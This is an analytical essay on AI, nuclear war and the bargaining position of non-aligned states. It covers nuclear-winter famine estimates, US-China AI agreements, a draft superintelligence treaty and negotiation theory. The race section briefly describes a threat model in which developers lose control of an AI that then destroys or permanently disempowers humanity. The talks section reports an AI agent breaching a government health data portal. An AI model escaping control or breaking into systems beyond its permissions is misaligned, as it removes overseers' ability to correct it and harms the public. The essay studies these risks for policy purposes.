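In *Nature Food* in 2022, Lili Xia, Alan Robock and colleagues estimated how nuclear war would affect food supplies. They put six amounts of soot into a climate model, five for wars between India and Pakistan and the largest for a war between the United States and Russia. They used the resulting weather to simulate catches of sea fish and harvests of maize, rice, soybeans and spring wheat, then calculated how many people each country could feed.

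| Soot (million tonnes) | Weapons used | Direct deaths (millions) | People without food after two years (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 27 | 255 |
| 16 | 250 | 52 | 926 |
| 27 | 250 | 97 | 1,426 |
| 37 | 250 | 127 | 2,081 |
| 47 | 500 | 164 | 2,512 |
| 150 | 4,400 | 360 | 5,341 |

The three wars with 250 weapons differ in the size of the bombs. In the smallest war, calories from the four crops fall by an average of 7 percent over the first five years. In the largest, they fall by about 90 percent in the third and fourth years. Hunger threatens more than nine people for each person the bombs kill in the smallest war, and about fifteen in the largest. Most of the people threatened by hunger live in countries that took no part in the fighting.

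These figures are for a scenario in which all international food trade stops, half the crops now fed to livestock go to people instead, farmers do not switch to hardier crops, and each person who is fed gets 1,911 kilocalories a day. The trade assumption matters most for countries that import much of their food, such as Egypt. This assumption is severe but not absurd, since governments do restrict exports when food is short. India banned most wheat exports in May 2022, after a heatwave and Russia's invasion of Ukraine had pushed up prices.

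The main dispute is over how much soot would reach the stratosphere. In 2018, Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, simulated a war with 100 weapons and found that too little soot reached the stratosphere to cool the climate for long. Robock and others objected that the simulated fire was in an area with much less to burn than a dense South Asian city.

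At the request of Congress, a US National Academies committee reviewed the effects of nuclear war, from the explosions and fires to the climate, harvests and society, in *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025). The committee found large uncertainties at every stage, including how much material would burn and how high the smoke would rise, and did not make its own estimate of the death toll. Xia and colleagues' numbers are best read as estimates of what would happen if the amount of soot they assumed reached the stratosphere, because how much a given war would put there is still unsettled.

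Neither study covers AI, which matters here only if it makes nuclear war more likely, and nobody has measured by how much it does. India and Pakistan, both nuclear-armed members of the Non-Aligned Movement, could also start a nuclear war.

### A race to superintelligence

Artificial superintelligence (ASI) would be AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly every mental task. In *Modeling the Geopolitics of AI Development*, Amadori, Alfour and colleagues (2025) tried to predict what would happen if the superpowers raced to build it without any agreement to prevent dangerous development. Their co-author Andrea Miotti runs ControlAI, a group that campaigns against superintelligence.

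Their central assumption is that access to AI will matter more than everything else that makes a country powerful. They also assume that AI will eventually do most AI research. From then on, the country with the best AI improves it fastest, so its lead grows until it has a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning that no rival can resist it. Both superpowers expect this, so they put the full resources of the state into the race.

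Amadori and colleagues see three ways for an AI race between superpowers to end. One superpower may win and dominate all other countries. The developers may lose control of their AI, which then wipes out humanity or permanently takes power from it. Or a superpower that is falling behind may attack its rival's AI programme while it still can, starting a major war. Such an attack becomes more likely if the superpower that is behind can see how far ahead its rival is.

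Other countries have almost no influence on the result of the race between the superpowers. Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea could delay it by withholding chips or the machines that make them, but Amadori and colleagues expect the superpowers to replace these suppliers within a few years. Amadori and colleagues have separately proposed a treaty among middle powers to prevent artificial superintelligence. Without something like it, a weaker state may resort to what they call the "Vassal's Wager", allying itself with one superpower and hoping that superpower wins.

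The wager succeeds only if the patron wins the AI race, keeps control of its AI and avoids a devastating war. A government that gave each of these an even chance and treated them as independent would put the chance of success at one in eight. Even if the wager succeeded, the government could not stop the patron from violating its sovereignty. Allied middle powers such as Japan would be continuing an existing policy by making this wager, but a non-aligned state would have to give up its non-alignment.

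Chatham House describes the United Arab Emirates as "a valued partner, not a vassal state" because it offered the United States capital, energy and a useful location in return for advanced AI. A superpower with artificial superintelligence might no longer need any of these. The Emirates' success is therefore good evidence of what a rich state can get now, during the race, but weak evidence of how the winner would treat it afterwards.

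#### Would a lead be decisive?

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that ASI would give its first developer a decisive military advantage only if it increased military power suddenly, since rivals could keep up with gradual progress, and if it could also defeat nuclear deterrence. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney doubts that an early ASI could defeat deterrence, because command systems can be cut off from outside networks and a first strike that missed even a few dozen warheads would invite retaliation.

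Capabilities also spread. A rival can copy published methods or steal a model's weights, and Chinese developers are already only months behind. But Delaney notes that China might be unable to compete even with the same models, because it has fewer chips to run them on. Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, simulated competition between blocs that differ in their AI technology, how widely they use it, and their hardware and capital. The blocs converged in some conditions, but in others the gap grew irreversibly. The researchers stress that many of the key factors are still deeply uncertain.

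Amadori and colleagues' prediction depends on their assumption that AI research will speed itself up for long enough. Rendall and colleagues see possible early signs of this acceleration in the work that AI agents already do for AI engineers, but also cite sceptics who expect procurement and production to slow its effects. If progress levels off first, Amadori and colleagues find the future much harder to predict, but they still expect middle powers to lose diplomatic leverage if companies based in the superpowers automate large parts of their economies.

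The spread of AI is only partly reassuring for smaller states. It makes domination by a single superpower less likely, but two evenly matched rivals can still go to war.

### Sabotage and the countries that host data centres

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that the great powers would sabotage any rival that tried to build ASI alone. They called the resulting stand-off "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. The mildest measures would be cyberattacks on data centres. Delaney describes how an attacker might escalate from there to covert sabotage, assassinations of researchers, missile strikes and finally nuclear weapons.

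Delaney splits the theory into three claims and estimates the probability of each, assuming the United States leads in AI development. The first is that China would expect an American ASI to strip it of nearly all its power (70 percent). If so, China would delay American development by at least six months through sabotage (60 percent), and the United States would then back down rather than risk a world war (60 percent). Multiplying these gives about a 25 percent chance that all three claims hold. The estimates are informed guesses, but even Delaney, a sympathetic analyst, thinks the stand-off will probably not work as intended.

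This debate is mostly about great powers attacking each other, but such attacks could also hit other countries. Katzke and Futerman expect a threatened state to consider striking chip factories as well as data centres, which would put Taiwan at risk. A data centre in a third country could also be a tempting target. In Delaney's analysis, one of the main restraints on China is fear of retaliation for an attack on American soil. That restraint would probably be weaker if the data centre were in Malaysia or the Emirates. But most American computing power is in the United States, so destroying a foreign site might not delay an American project much.

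A host government would have trouble judging its risk. Delaney points out that no clear line separates ordinary AI development from a project dangerous enough to provoke an attack, and a host may not know what its foreign tenants are training. An attack on large American sites could also harm countries without data centres by cutting off their access to AI services as abruptly as the export order of June 2026 did.

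The Gulf states already face a simpler version of this threat. The American commentator Larry Johnson writes in *Iran Has Found the AI Bubble's Pressure Point* that Iranian drones damaged two Amazon data centres in the Emirates and one in Bahrain in March 2026. He adds that Amazon told customers in September that it could not restore data held only in its Bahrain region. In November Mohsen Rezaei, Iran's top national security official, threatened to attack the data centres that American companies are building in the Gulf if the United States resumed the war. *Iran threatens to turn America's AI boom into an economic nightmare*, in Gulf News, doubts that Iran could do the economic damage Rezaei promised, because Gulf air defences have intercepted attacks before and most American AI infrastructure is elsewhere.

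Iran's attacks in Bahrain and the Emirates show that an American data centre can become a military target in a country that did not decide to start the war. However, Iran's aim was to hurt the United States, not to stop superintelligence, and both countries also host American forces.

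## What do the great powers settle between themselves, and who is left out?

The United States and China have begun to discuss the dangers of AI with each other, and in November 2026 they agreed with Russia to talk about nuclear risks. So far they have issued short political statements instead of treaties, and no published text obliges them to tell other countries anything.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed on AI

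The first agreement, in which Russia took no part, was a single sentence. Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima in November 2024 and "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes* quotes the White House statement and reports that China's official summary made the same point. The agreement rules out a machine that launches missiles by itself, but not software that warns a president of an attack or recommends a response. Neither government can check the other's command systems.

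In Beijing in May 2026, President Trump and Xi agreed to hold a formal dialogue on AI, according to the South China Morning Post (2026). They named it the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" in Washington that September. The White House announced the results in a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). According to passages quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the dialogue will cover risks and benefits, and the two countries also agreed to set up a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". Trump uses "super intelligence" to mean all AI, so the dialogue is not specifically about artificial superintelligence. China's Foreign Ministry said the two sides would also sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to CBS News' *Trump and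 Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) points out that the announcement of a US-China channel for AI incidents left open which incidents would justify using it and what information each side would share. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one alerts the other. Triolo thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent that breaks into websites in either country.

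Such incidents can also affect third countries. The same VOA article mentions that Australia found an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. The channel's published terms do not require the United States to warn even an ally like Australia about such a break-in, and a non-aligned country would have even less reason to expect a warning.

Governments have accepted a duty to warn other countries about nuclear accidents, but there is no equivalent for AI. In April 1986 workers at a Swedish power plant detected fallout from Chernobyl before the Soviet government had admitted that anything was wrong. Five months later, states adopted a convention that requires a government to notify any country its nuclear accident may physically affect. The United States, China and the Soviet Union all joined it.

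#### What the Shenzhen meeting added

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. Before the meeting, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that the two sides expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control, but it attributes no AI commitment to Trump.

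Bessent told the broadcaster CNBC that the two leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. This is the most important result for military AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement included it. The agreement covers far more than the Lima sentence on nuclear weapons, but diplomats negotiating over autonomous weapons in Geneva have no text to quote. "Involved" could also mean very little. An officer who approves a long list of targets recommended by software is involved in the decision, and American commanders already describe their strikes on Iran this way.

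The next day Trump told reporters that the United States and China could set up safeguards together and portrayed them as the only leading players in the field. *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reports that he also said the administration would not allow American companies to build data centres overseas. If this became policy, it would disrupt the plans of countries such as the United Arab Emirates and Malaysia, which had no part in the talks.

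### Three presidents and four promises

Vladimir Putin joined Trump and Xi in Shenzhen for the first summit of the three countries' leaders. Their declaration, which Xinhua published in full as *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), has four points, and none mentions AI.

In the first, the three commit, as permanent members of the Security Council, to reforming the United Nations, but they do not mention the wider representation on the Council that smaller states have sought since Bandung. In the second, they promise more refined petroleum. In the third, the leaders agree that the International Criminal Court "must not abuse" its jurisdiction. None of the three countries belongs to the court, which has issued a warrant for Putin's arrest, but more than a hundred others do. In the last, they repeat that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and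 promise a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons.

According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin end historic summit*, the summit unnerved smaller countries, which feared the three leaders wanted to divide the world into spheres of influence. Ukraine was the obvious example. Trump said the leaders had discussed the wars in Ukraine and Iran, but Daily Sabah's *Trump, Xi, Putin end historic trilateral with 'peace declaration'* notes that the declaration mentions neither, so Ukrainians and Iranians cannot tell from it whether the three agreed on anything that concerns them.

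### Nuclear arms control after New START

The promised dialogue would start without any treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, because the last one, New START, expired on 5 February 2026. It had allowed each country 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers in total, according to RTVE's *Rusia abre la puerta a un diálogo sobre "los riesgos nucleares"* (2026). The two countries also inspected each other's bases until the COVID-19 pandemic halted inspections in March 2020, and exchanged data until Russia suspended its participation in 2023. Washington used to publish both sides' totals, so other governments have also lost a regular count.

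Russia offered to keep the main limits for a time. The United States preferred to seek a better agreement that included China, according to Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026). China has little reason to join. It has more than 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia have over 5,000 each, and Beijing wants them to make deep cuts first, as Kang explains in *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit*. In Shenzhen, Xi instead proposed a crisis communication mechanism for the three powers. The day after the summit, Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, saw no basis for expecting negotiations soon. He also wanted any future framework to cover new military technologies, which could bring AI into nuclear talks but would complicate them.

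Under arrangements that survive from the Cold War, the United States and Russia still warn each other before certain missile launches and run nuclear risk reduction centres around the clock. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* considers a three-way agreement on launch warnings one of the more realistic next steps. China has no such agreement with the United States, but it chose to notify Washington and some other governments before missile tests over the Pacific in 2024 and 2026. After the 2024 test, the president's office of Kiribati, an island state in the region where the missile came down, complained that it had received no warning.

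### A draft treaty with two countries in charge

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California has warned for years that artificial superintelligence would probably kill everyone. Four of its researchers have drafted a detailed treaty to prevent this (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*). They concede that the political will for it does not exist, but the draft is useful because it spells out who would hold power in a deal led by Washington and Beijing.

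The proposed agreement is meant to include nearly every country. It would attract members with security and access to AI infrastructure, and economic sanctions could be used where incentives fail. But the Executive Council running it would initially have only two members, the United States and China. The council would set policy and the budget, approve challenge inspections of suspicious sites and appoint the head of a technical body that does the daily work. It could act only if both members agreed, and either could veto the technical body's decisions.

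The council could admit more members. Scher and colleagues expect these to be states with significant power or particular leverage over AI development, which describes the Netherlands or South Korea much better than Kenya. The council could select other countries to attend some discussions, but they would have no vote. In return, only council members would pay the regular budget. Scher and colleagues compare the council to the Board of Governors of the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN-linked body that inspects nuclear sites. But that board has 35 members from every region, many of them non-aligned.

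#### What other countries would have to accept

The draft limits AI development by the number of arithmetic operations used in training. Any country could train models freely with up to 10^22 operations, which would take 16 Nvidia H100 chips about a week. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would need approval, and larger runs would be illegal everywhere, with a few possible exceptions for uses such as medicine. The 10^24 ceiling is a hundredth of the threshold in California's frontier AI law.

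Suppose an Indonesian company wanted to train a medium-sized model for the country's languages, using 5 × 10^22 operations. It would have to give the technical body its code and supervised access to all its training data. An American and a Chinese inspector would then come to the data centre, and training could start only if both approved in writing. Companies in the United States and China would face the same procedure, but no Indonesian inspector could refuse them. Indonesia could still help monitor other parties' chips and, if the council agreed, take part in challenge inspections.

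Countries would have 120 days to move every group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, into declared facilities open to inspectors. They would have to update their registers at least every 90 days and get permission to move chips, even within their own borders. A ministry could keep two ordinary servers with eight H100s each outside this system, but adding a third in the same building would bring all three under monitoring. Running existing AI models would remain legal.

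A country could refuse to join, but the parties would then deny it advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them. A country that imports all its chips would therefore lose a great deal by refusing. If a country that refused tried to build superintelligence, the parties could move from diplomacy and sanctions to disrupting the project by other means.

### The case for a small group, and the case against

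The main reasons to start with the United States and China are their control over computing power and the speed with which two countries can agree. They had about 90 percent of the computing power in Pilz and colleagues' 2025 dataset, so a limit that both accepted would immediately cover most frontier training. A treaty among 150 other countries would cover very little of it. Two governments can also agree faster than the 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), any of which can block a decision.

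Small membership also makes verification easier. Inspectors of AI data centres would see trade secrets and perhaps military ones, and each additional country with full access increases the risk of a leak. The rules would also need frequent revision, because better algorithms let developers build equally capable models with fewer operations. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number needed falls by a factor of three each year. Under their draft, the head of the technical body could tighten a threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both council members approved it.

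Even with these advantages, the United States and China would need help from other governments. Scher and colleagues expect that if only those two countries stopped, the next closest developer would catch up with today's frontier within a couple of years. Other governments would therefore have to find hidden chips, report them and keep researchers away from banned work. A government that helped write the rules has more reason to do this properly than one that joined under threat of sanctions. Inspectors would have trouble proving that a reluctant government was doing only the minimum.

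The council could also loosen the rules. If both members decided that they needed larger models, they could raise the ceiling, and no other party could stop them, even if its own population would share the danger. If the two members disagreed, either could block a necessary change.

Another objection is that the draft would preserve the leaders' advantage. The United States and China would start with the best models, the most chips and the most experienced engineers, and their companies could go on using models that nobody else would be allowed to match. Open models reduce this gap, since Scher and colleagues would not try to recall those already published. The draft is also stricter with the leaders than the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which lets five countries keep their weapons, because the draft's ceiling on new training applies to everyone.

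The strength of these objections depends on how dangerous superintelligence is and how soon it could arrive. If it is near and likely to kill everyone, a country without a vote is still much safer under this treaty than without it. A government that considers the threat remote would see the treaty as a licensing system run by its two strongest competitors. The draft has no fixed end date, and its restrictions could last for decades.

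### The hotline and the test ban of 1963

The United States and the Soviet Union made two agreements in 1963 that show when deals among a few states help the states left out. The first, a memorandum signed in June, set up the hotline, a direct teletype link between the two governments. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, some messages between their leaders had taken hours to arrive. The hotline's main cable ran through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, so neutral Sweden and Finland carried messages they had no right to read.

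During the June 1967 war between Israel and its Arab neighbours, Israeli forces attacked the American ship *Liberty*, and Washington used the link to tell Moscow why American aircraft were heading towards the area. Egypt, a founder of the Non-Aligned Movement, was fighting in that war and had no access to the link, but it benefited if the superpowers avoided a clash nearby. Third countries gave up nothing for this protection. An AI incident channel could help them in the same way, but the AI channel has no published operating rules, whereas the annex to the 1963 memorandum specified the link's equipment and cable route.

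The second agreement, the Partial Test Ban Treaty, addressed a longstanding demand of non-aligned countries. Indian Prime Minister Jawaharlal Nehru called for a halt to nuclear testing in April 1954, a month after an American hydrogen bomb test contaminated Pacific islanders and a Japanese fishing crew. In 1962 eight non-aligned countries in the Geneva disarmament talks proposed a scientific commission to investigate suspected tests. The superpowers could not agree on inspections for underground explosions, which are hard to tell from earthquakes.

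In July 1963 negotiators from the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union met in Moscow and took only ten days to agree on a ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They were able to agree because they left out underground tests. More than a hundred countries signed the treaty. Radioactive fallout soon declined, which benefited people everywhere, but the superpowers moved their tests underground and carried out more after 1963 than before. France and China refused to join. France tested in the atmosphere until 1974 and China until 1980.

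The test ban is good evidence that outsiders will accept a treaty they did not write if it requires little of them. Most signatories had no nuclear tests to give up, and none had to admit foreign inspectors, because countries could detect atmospheric explosions from a distance. MIRI's draft would require much more of them, including control over their chips and access to their training data. Unlike the test ban, it also could not work with holdouts, since Scher and colleagues consider a single superintelligence built outside the agreement about as dangerous as a large nuclear war.

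The three drafters of the test ban also kept a veto over changes to it. Any party could propose an amendment, and a third of the parties could force a conference on it, but no amendment could pass without the votes of the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union. In 1988 a group including Indonesia, Mexico and Yugoslavia used this procedure to seek a ban on underground tests as well. The conference met in New York in January 1991. The United States and Britain opposed the amendment, and the delegates never put it to a vote. Instead they voted 74 to 2 to continue consultations, with the same two countries against, and the treaty stayed as it was.

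## Why does an equal vote give smaller states so little influence?

Most arms talks give no country a special veto like the one in the 1963 test ban. Governments with equal votes still have unequal influence, though, because some lose more than others when talks fail. A government can demand more for joining an agreement if it has a good outside option, meaning that it can manage well without the agreement.

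### How outside options set the terms

In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed a rule for how two parties would divide the gain from an agreement. Suppose an agreement on military AI is worth 100 in total to a great power and a group of smaller states. Without it, the great power gets 60, since it can develop whatever weapons it likes, and the group gets 10. That totals 70, so the agreement creates a gain of 30.

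Under Nash's rule, the two sides choose the division that maximizes the product of their gains. If the great power takes 20 of the 30 and the group takes 10, the product is 200. If each takes 15, the product is 225, the largest possible. Each side therefore receives its outside option plus 15, so the great power ends up with 75 and the group with 25, even though they split the gain equally.

| Situation | Great power without a deal | Group without a deal | Gain from a deal | Settlement (great power, group) |
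|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 60 | 10 | 30 | 75, 25 |
| Group raises its own outside option | 60 | 25 | 15 | 67.5, 32.5 |
| Group cuts the great power's outside option | 45 | 10 | 45 | 67.5, 32.5 |
| Both outside options are high | 80 | 25 | −5 | No agreement |

The settlement depends only on the difference between the two sides' outside options, so the group can gain 7.5 either by adding 15 to its own option or by taking 15 from the great power's. But if the talks fail, the group has 25 if it improved its own option and 10 if it only weakened the great power's.

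Weakening a great power also invites retaliation. Suppose the group withholds a mineral, which reduces the great power's outside option by 10, and the great power responds with tariffs that reduce the group's by 10. The great power's outside option is now 50 and the group's is zero. They would still settle at 75 and 25, but the group would be worse off than before if they did not settle.

In the last row, the two sides could get a combined 105 without a treaty, but the treaty is worth only 100, so no division of it can satisfy both. They could agree only if the treaty became more valuable, for example because an accident convinced both that the weapons were dangerous, or if one side came to expect less from going without it.

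#### What the example assumes

The example assumes that both sides know all these values, can measure them in the same unit and can divide the total in any proportion. States cannot adopt a fraction of a ban, but negotiators can adjust its exceptions, inspections and the aid that comes with it. The example also assumes that the smaller states act as one, that everyone keeps the agreement and that the two sides are equally good at bargaining. If the great power's skill or patience won it two thirds of the gain, the first settlement would be 80 and 20.

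A rival model, which Ken Binmore, Avner Shaked and John Sutton tested in the 1980s, leads to different advice. Here a party receives its outside option only if it abandons the talks for good, so a threat to leave matters only if the party would get more by leaving than by staying. Two equally patient parties would otherwise split the 100 evenly, but the great power can get 60 by leaving, so it receives 60 and the group gets 40. Raising the group's outside option from 10 to 25 would achieve nothing, since the group already expects more than that, while cutting the great power's to 45 would bring an even split.

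Nash's version probably fits arms control better, because governments keep building weapons while they negotiate and can benefit from the lack of a rule without leaving the talks. But the disagreement is a reason not to treat the two strategies as interchangeable.

Neither model covers countries absent from the talks or politics within each government. Both also treat each side's wishes as fixed, although diplomats spend much of their time trying to change them.

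### When a few states start without the rest

Powerful states can also act first and change what other countries face if they stay out of an arrangement. The American political scientist Lloyd Gruber called this "go-it-alone power" in *Ruling the World* (2000). A few governments create an arrangement that suits them, and countries outside it begin to lose trade, investment or security. Those countries might have preferred to have no arrangement at all, but they can no longer choose that. They then join voluntarily and may still be worse off than before it was created.

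The numbers above can show how this happens. Suppose that without an agreement, the group of smaller states would originally have had 30 and the great power 60. They would have settled on 35 for the group and 65 for the great power. Now the great power forms a club with a few partners and excludes the group, which would then have only 10 without an agreement. The new settlement gives the group 25 and the great power 75. The group is right to accept, since 25 is better than 10, but it had 30 before the club existed. Its signature therefore doesn't show that it is satisfied with the arrangement.

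North American trade was one of Gruber's main examples. He argued that Mexico sought a free trade agreement with the United States largely because the 1988 US-Canada agreement threatened to draw investment and export orders away from Mexico. Other scholars put more weight on President Carlos Salinas's wish to make his market reforms hard to reverse. The two explanations are difficult to separate because nobody can observe what Mexico would have done if its neighbours had not signed first.

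In *Has Realism Become Cost-Benefit Analysis?*, Rosecrance praised Gruber's insight into why states join institutions they would avoid if they followed balance-of-power logic. He disagreed with Gruber about why states now do less to balance against strong rivals and why international institutions have become stronger and more numerous.

The draft superintelligence treaty by Scher and colleagues would use go-it-alone power openly, since a country that stayed out would lose its supply of advanced chips. Smaller states can seldom make a great power worse off for staying out of an arms treaty. If a hundred of them give up a weapon, a great power outside their treaty keeps its own and faces fewer opponents that have it.

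### How consensus worked in trade talks

The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) governed most world trade from 1948 until the World Trade Organization (WTO) replaced it in 1995. Its members took decisions by consensus, so even the smallest could formally block a decision the United States wanted. *In the Shadow of Law or Power?* (Steinberg, 2002) examines why the results still favoured the largest economies.

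Steinberg distinguished two ways of reaching consensus. In law-based bargaining, governments rely on the procedural rules. Any of them can refuse a proposal that would harm it, so the result leaves nobody worse off and divides the gains roughly evenly. In power-based bargaining, they also use advantages outside the rules, such as the size of their markets, and the result can be lopsided or even harm some members. Steinberg found that governments used law-based bargaining to launch rounds of trade talks and power-based bargaining to close them. Smaller countries therefore had the most influence at the launch, but members don't write binding law until a round closes.

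Many developing countries did not want the new rules on patents and services negotiated in the Uruguay Round of trade talks, which ran from 1986 to 1994. To conclude the round, the United States and the European Community put all the agreements into a single package and then withdrew from the old GATT. A country that refused the package would have kept its old GATT membership but lost its guaranteed terms of access to the world's two largest markets. Developing countries still had a veto, but the prospect of losing that access deterred them from using it.

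Powerful members had good reasons to keep the consensus rule. They learned from weaker governments' objections what those governments would accept in a draft, and Steinberg argues that they used this information to set the agenda, which the European Community and the United States dominated. He calls the practice "organized hypocrisy" because it let members honour the principle of equality while unequal power shaped the outcomes.

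The method stopped working in the next round of trade talks, which began in Doha in 2001. Members never completed that round as a package, partly because Brazil, China and India had become large enough markets to refuse terms they disliked. Brazil and India are non-aligned, but few other non-aligned countries could have done the same. A great power also has less to withdraw in talks that concern only weapons, unless it brings in trade or aid.

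### Why a veto protects the status quo

A veto lets a government stop a change but not obtain one. Imagine a forum of 128 states in which 120 want to ban a weapon, five want a political declaration and three want no agreement at all. A majority vote would give the 120 their ban. But if the forum decides by consensus, as the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons do, the three can get what they want by objecting, without persuading anyone.

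All 128 states have the same veto, but it is most useful to those that prefer the status quo. A new weapon is usually lawful until states agree on a specific rule against it, although the general laws of war apply to its use. If negotiations fail, the country developing the weapon can therefore continue, despite the fears of other countries. The three objectors may also offer to let a text through if the others weaken it. A majority that wants some result will often accept the weaker text, so the treaty reflects the wishes of its least willing members.

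Adding members makes consensus harder to reach, because each new one may object. *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?*, a study of the GATT and WTO, examines whether a regime that decides by consensus becomes less able to deepen cooperation as it grows. GATT had 23 founding members, and the WTO has more than 160.

Consensus helps any state that opposes a new rule, and smaller states also use their veto to protect themselves. The Conference on Disarmament, a forum of 65 states in Geneva, works by consensus too. In May 2009 its members agreed to start negotiating a ban on producing the uranium and plutonium used in nuclear weapons. Pakistan, a member of the Non-Aligned Movement, then blocked the talks, because a halt to production would have left India with the larger stockpile. The United States supported the negotiations but could not get them started.

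When one state blocks a treaty, a majority can sometimes take it to another forum. In August 1996 India blocked the Conference on Disarmament from adopting the treaty to ban all nuclear tests. Australia, an American ally, took the same text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it in September by 158 votes to three. But the treaty cannot enter into force until 44 listed countries ratify it, and India, which is one of them, has never signed.

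This manoeuvre worked because the five recognised nuclear powers supported the text. Outvoting a great power is less useful when the aim is to limit its own weapons, because it can decline to join the treaty that the majority adopts. Many smaller states therefore accept consensus in the hope of keeping the great powers in the negotiations, even though it lets those powers block any proposal.

### Keohane's Lilliputians

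The political scientist Robert Keohane asked what small states could do about this in *Lilliputians' Dilemmas* (1969), an essay on recent books about small states and alliances. Its title refers to the tiny people who tie down Gulliver in Jonathan Swift's novel. Keohane classified states by the influence their leaders believe they can have, rather than by population or wealth. A great power's leaders think it can have a large, perhaps decisive, effect on the international system by itself. A middle power's leaders think it cannot do much alone but may have an effect through a small group or an international institution. A small power's leaders think it can never have a significant effect, alone or in a small group.

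A small power has to rely on large groups, in which each member has little influence and bigger countries may lead. A coalition of ten can give a middle power such as Indonesia real influence, but a Pacific island state may need a hundred partners and will have to compromise with all of them.

A small state can gain influence by joining an alliance and swaying a single great power from within it. Keohane drew on the economists Mancur Olson and Richard Zeckhauser, who argued that small allies tend to pay less than their share for a common defence because the largest member will provide most of it anyway. Non-aligned states give up this advantage in return for their independence.

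Small states can also use international organisations to establish what counts as acceptable conduct. *Lilliputians' Dilemmas* cites the General Assembly's 1965 debates and resolutions on non-intervention as an example. That year the Assembly adopted a declaration against intervention in other countries' affairs by 109 votes to none, with Britain abstaining. The United States voted for it eight months after landing troops in the Dominican Republic, and said it considered the text a political statement, not law. The Soviet Union also voted for it, and invaded Czechoslovakia in 1968.

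The principle of non-intervention mattered more in court. In 1986 the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had broken it in Nicaragua, a member of the Non-Aligned Movement. The court used General Assembly declarations as part of its evidence that the principle was customary law. The declarations helped Nicaragua win its case, but the United States then vetoed a Security Council resolution calling on it to comply with the judgment.

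### How smaller states change what others want

Some scholars are more optimistic because they think governments' wishes can change during negotiations. The political scientists Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink described how a new standard of conduct, or norm, spreads. Committed individuals and organisations first persuade some governments to adopt it. Once enough have done so, others follow more quickly, even without pressure at home, because they want to look legitimate, fit in or be well thought of. Finally, people take the norm for granted.

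In their account, the turning point rarely comes before a third of all states have accepted the norm, which today would mean about 65 UN members. One of their main cases was women's right to vote. Campaigners needed more than 80 years, from the 1848 convention at Seneca Falls in the United States to 1930, to win it in 20 countries, then about a third of the total. About 48 more countries adopted it in the next twenty years. New Zealand, Australia and Finland went first, and Britain and the United States followed ten to twenty years later.

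Finnemore and Sikkink admitted that nobody had explained why the turning point comes when it does, so a third is a pattern in past cases, and reaching it does not guarantee success. They also thought some states matter more than others, either because of their moral standing or because the norm cannot achieve its purpose without them. For a rule on military AI, the United States, China and Russia clearly belong to the second group. Women's suffrage is also an easier case than weapons, because New Zealand took no military risk by acting before Britain, whereas a government that gives up a weapon has to consider whether its rivals will do the same.

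#### Evidence from negotiators

The political scientist Diana Panke found that small countries, which have fewer staff, influence negotiations most when they concentrate on a few important issues, build up expertise, chair meetings, help to set the agenda and start persuading others early. A chair can decide which proposals go into the first draft, and other delegations must then argue to remove them. This advantage is probably smallest on the most disputed questions, because governments watch the chair closely when they think a lot is at stake.

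International organisations suit these methods. According to *Small State Foreign Policy* (2018), small states prefer to work through these organisations because they reduce differences in power, reduce the resources that diplomacy requires and constrain large states. Such research usually groups countries by size, so it covers allies such as Luxembourg as well as non-aligned states.

Between May 2018 and July 2019, Panke and colleagues asked national delegates to 49 international organisations whether they usually saw their country's position reflected in the final outcome. The 997 respondents, from 173 countries, gave an average score of 3.58 on a scale from one to five. Delegates were more satisfied if they put more work into the talks and had more freedom in how to negotiate. Those from powerful countries tended to be more satisfied, but this was statistically significant in only some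 analyses.

The results are less encouraging for arms control, as the Conference on Disarmament was among the lowest-scoring bodies. Satisfaction was lower in organisations with more members and in those where delegates mostly exchanged demands, concessions and threats. Deciding by consensus made no significant difference to satisfaction, although it protects every member from being outvoted.

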